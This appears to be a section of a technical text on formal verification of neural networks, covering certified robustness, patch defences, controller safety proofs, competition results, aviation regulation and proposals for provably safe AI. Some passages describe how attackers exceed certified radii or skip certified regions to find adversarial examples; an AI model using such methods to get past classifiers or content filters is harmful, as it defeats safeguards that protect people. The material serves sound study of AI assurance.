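A check can take less computation if we accept a limited rate of mistakes. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certification step of randomized smoothing with a quick test on a single noisy copy of the input. In a simple version, the input passes if the network's highest score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of unlabelled inputs, using a method related to conformal prediction, to limit the share of future inputs that pass even though an attack has changed their label. On ImageNet, with an L2 radius of 0.14 and a limit of 5%, 56% of the images passed, compared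 with 70% for full smoothing. The test needed 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those runs were used only to choose the label.

This limit holds on average, so the rate can be much higher for one class of images. It also holds only if the clean inputs behind the attacks resemble the sample. That condition fails if an attacker picks out the most vulnerable images instead of changing whichever ones arrive.

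A sticker on a road sign can greatly change every pixel it covers and leave the rest of the image alone. Defences against such patches hide parts of the image with masks, chosen so that every patch up to a given size is covered by at least one mask. Earlier methods certify an image if its label stays the same under every pair of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if a clean image passes this test, no successfully attacked version of it can pass. The mask that hides the patch brings back the original label, which differs from the label the attacked image gets without a mask, so the labels never all agree.

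MRCert adds a second test, which looks for one mask after which no three further masks change the label. If it finds such a mask, it returns and certifies that label. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, MRCert reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched images, where the best earlier method failed completely. The guarantee assumes that every input is a clean image with at most one patch, no larger than the stated size.

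### An attacker who ignores the region

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They point out that a certificate gives a distance within which the label cannot change. It does not show whether the label is correct or whether somebody has already tampered with the input.

Suppose a classifier labels numbers below 1 as A and all others as B. An attacker replaces the original input 0, whose correct label is A, with 3. The label changes to B, and a certifier with ε = 0.5 approves it because the boundary is 2 away. The operator sees a certified B with no sign of the attack. Cullen and colleagues give an even simpler example, a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which makes it useless even though every input gets a certificate.

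The first example does not contradict the result of Mangal and colleagues, because their proof assumes an attacker who moves the input by at most ε, here 0.5, and this one moved it by 3. The disagreement is about whether real attackers stay within such a limit, and Cullen and colleagues think they often do not. Attackers can rotate an image, or measure their changes by a different distance from the one in the certificate. A visible certificate can even help them, because they can skip the area it covers when searching for an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

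The paper also warns about people relying on the word "guarantee". An operator who believes a model is certified against attacks may drop other safeguards, which the paper calls security theatre. It accepts the objection that partial protection is better than none, but predicts that false confidence will do more harm.

Mangal and colleagues had made the case for certification two years earlier. They treat robustness within a small ball as a minimum requirement, because a network that fails on imperceptible changes is not ready for security-critical use. They add that the methods apply to other changes, for example by bounding the angle of a rotation instead of the pixel values. Within its region, a proof also ends the cycle in which better attacks break each new defence. Brau and colleagues, who favour certification, concede the 2025 paper's central point, writing that a certificate shows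 that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. To certify correctness, a model would need access to the true answer while running, and "no current paradigm comes close".

The small size of certified regions matters more in some applications than in others. Physics limits the noise of a sensor, and a file format limits the rounding errors in a compressed image, so a small region can describe those disturbances well. A person who alters a picture to get it past a content filter can make larger changes, so a certificate rules out only the least visible attacks.

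### Guarantees for every possible input

Proofs of robustness around selected inputs cannot establish robustness everywhere. As the section on specifications explained, some neighbouring inputs must lie on opposite sides of a boundary between classes. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes from this that local robustness always fails at some points, even if it has been proved at others.

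A weaker property can hold for all inputs if the classifier may abstain. Cullen and colleagues define it to mean that, for any two inputs at most ε apart, the classifier gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. Lipschitz-bounded networks can achieve this by answering only where they have a certificate of radius ε/2. If two answered inputs at most ε apart had different labels, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both and would need both labels, which is impossible. The property does not depend on a test set, but it does not guarantee that the labels are correct, and a classifier that always abstains satisfies it.

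For controllers, a proof over a whole set of states can give something more useful. Suppose a machine has one state x and is safe while x lies between −1 and 1. At each step x drifts outwards by 20%, a controller pushes back with u = −0.5x, and a disturbance d of at most 0.2 acts in either direction:

**next x = 1.2x + u + d**

The function B(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is zero or more exactly when the machine is safe. A verifier now has to prove one claim:

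**for all x with B(x) ≥ 0 and all d from −0.2 to 0.2: B(next x) ≥ 0**

The next x equals 0.7x + d, which lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so B is at least 0.1 and the claim is true. A machine that starts safe is therefore safe after one step, and by the same argument after every later step, even though the verifier checked only one.

In realistic systems, some states that look safe lead unavoidably to danger. A car one metre from a wall has not hit it yet, but at high speed it will. Developers therefore train a second network to serve as B, so that it is positive only in states from which the controller can avoid the danger. Such a network is called a neural safety certificate, and the VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve consists of claims about networks of this type. The claim must hold over the entire set of states that the certificate marks as safe, which is far larger than a ball around one test input.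 A counterexample shows that the certificate is wrong at some state, but not that the machine would crash from there.

### Controllers in a closed loop

A tool can also follow the machine through time. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds what the controller may do in them, uses the equations of motion to bound where the machine can go next, and repeats this for the next step. The computed bounds can become much too wide. In the toy machine, if the tool bounds the controller separately, it uses only the fact that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and not the fact that u always pushes against x. The upper limit it computes for the next x is then 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.9. After five steps the computed limit is about 18, while the real machine never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

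ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify controlled systems, has a category for neural controllers. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, the same as in 2025. This table shows selected results from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). A dash means the report gives no result for that tool.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
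|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | undecided |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | – | undecided |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | – | undecided |

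In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and the tools must show that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The starting distance can be anything from 79 to 100 metres, so one proof covers many situations, including everything the controller does during those five seconds. In the quadrotor benchmark, the aircraft must settle at a given height within five seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting positions and speeds into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were 100 times narrower.

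The two navigation controllers have the same structure and the same task. The developers trained the second one with sets of states instead of single points to model the uncertainty about the robot's state, a method related to certified training. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first controller and 2 seconds for the second.

No tool proved that the spacecraft in the docking benchmark stays below its speed limit, although the system has only four state variables and linear equations of motion. The limit falls as the spacecraft gets closer to its target. At the nearest starting point, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396, so even a small overestimate of the speed makes the proof fail. The set of states that CORA computed kept growing, although the simulated flights looked stable. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting speeds.

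A closed-loop proof also depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. The controllers in these benchmarks update their output at fixed intervals and hold it in between, but immrax models the controller as reacting continuously. On an inverted pendulum, the other three tools proved the specification, while immrax found a violation for its continuous version. In a benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each piece of advice. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved safety for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and found a violation for one who always picks the worst.

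The proofs cover short periods, mostly between one and twenty seconds, and the controllers have at most a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025. The main progress was in speed. For example, the time for one of JuliaReach's longest proofs fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Remaining life of aircraft equipment

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, has contributed an industrial example to VNN-COMP. Its convolutional networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from recent sensor readings, so that an airline can replace the part when it wears out rather than on a fixed schedule. Some specifications require the estimate to stay nearly constant when a few readings change by a limited percentage. Others require it to move in the right direction, so that signs of wear never lengthen the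 predicted life. The rest require it to stay within a given range for certain ranges of readings.

In 2026, seven tools decided all 62 instances, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, so several independent tools can handle networks of this size. The 62 answers cover only 62 regions of the input space, and an engineer has to examine each counterexample. If the region lets a reading change by a large percentage, perhaps the estimate should change too, in which case the requirement is wrong.

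*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins, used the same estimator as its case study. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the evidence that a trained model behaves as intended. Developers of conventional aviation software get such evidence by tracing each line of code to a requirement, which is impossible for learned weights. The report concluded that formal methods can supply part of the evidence, mainly on stability and robustness, as a complement to testing. It also described their limits, including the size of network the tools can handle.

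### What regulators and standards ask for

In its guidance on machine learning, the second issue of which came out in 2024, EASA expects a developer to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that the trained model is stable and robust within them. EASA accepts formal methods as one way to show this but does not require them. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

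The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to choose and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. It does not set a minimum radius or a minimum share of certified inputs, so a developer can follow it and still obtain a weak result.

Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, the EU AI Act will require those systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. It does not require a proof, so a developer could rely on adversarial training or input monitoring instead. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but EU lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules on AI.

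None of these texts treats a set of certificates as sufficient, and each leaves the developer to justify the region and the condition for the system's intended use.

### Formal guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems far more capable than a cruise controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the pendulum benchmark, these would be the equations of motion, the permitted range of angles, and a tool such as CORA.

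They argue that testing is not good enough for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because it cannot rule out dangerous behaviour. Instead, the AI system can propose an action or a piece of software, and a separate checker can block it unless it comes with a valid proof. The proof need not cover the system's own weights, and proving anything about those would be hopeless for today's large language models. They also expect AI to do much of the work of writing models and proofs.

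Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as its model of that world is accurate and someone has measured the starting conditions. For the dangers that matter most, such as an engineered pathogen spreading through a population, there is neither an accurate enough model nor the necessary measurements. Dickson doubts that more capable AI will change this soon, because much of what is missing is data.

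The specification is also a difficulty. As the section on specifications explained, nobody can write down the right answer as a formula, even for images. Mangal and colleagues, who defend certification, add that a second network cannot judge whether two images mean the same thing, because an attacker can fool both networks at once. This objection applies more strongly to "harm to people", which is a much vaguer concept than "the same picture".

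Supporters of the programme reply that a guarantee can be useful without being absolute. If the world model includes uncertainty, the proof can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of this. Its method keeps many candidate theories of the world and weights them by how well they fit the data so far. Before each action, it searches for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high risk of harm, and can reject the action if it finds one. This removes the need for a single correct model, but the bound holds only if one of the candidates is close to the truth, and somebody still has to define harm.

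Supporters can also start with software. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its language, so the gap between model and reality is much smaller than it is for epidemics. Two researchers built the verifier Vibecheck with an AI programming agent, which supports the expectation that AI will make proof tools easier to build.

The closed-loop results of 2026 support Dickson's objection on a small scale. An inverted pendulum has only two state variables and its equations are centuries old, yet the verdict on its controller reversed when the assumption about the controller's timing changed. To know which verdict applies to a real pendulum, someone has to find out how often its controller updates, and better proof tools would not provide that information.
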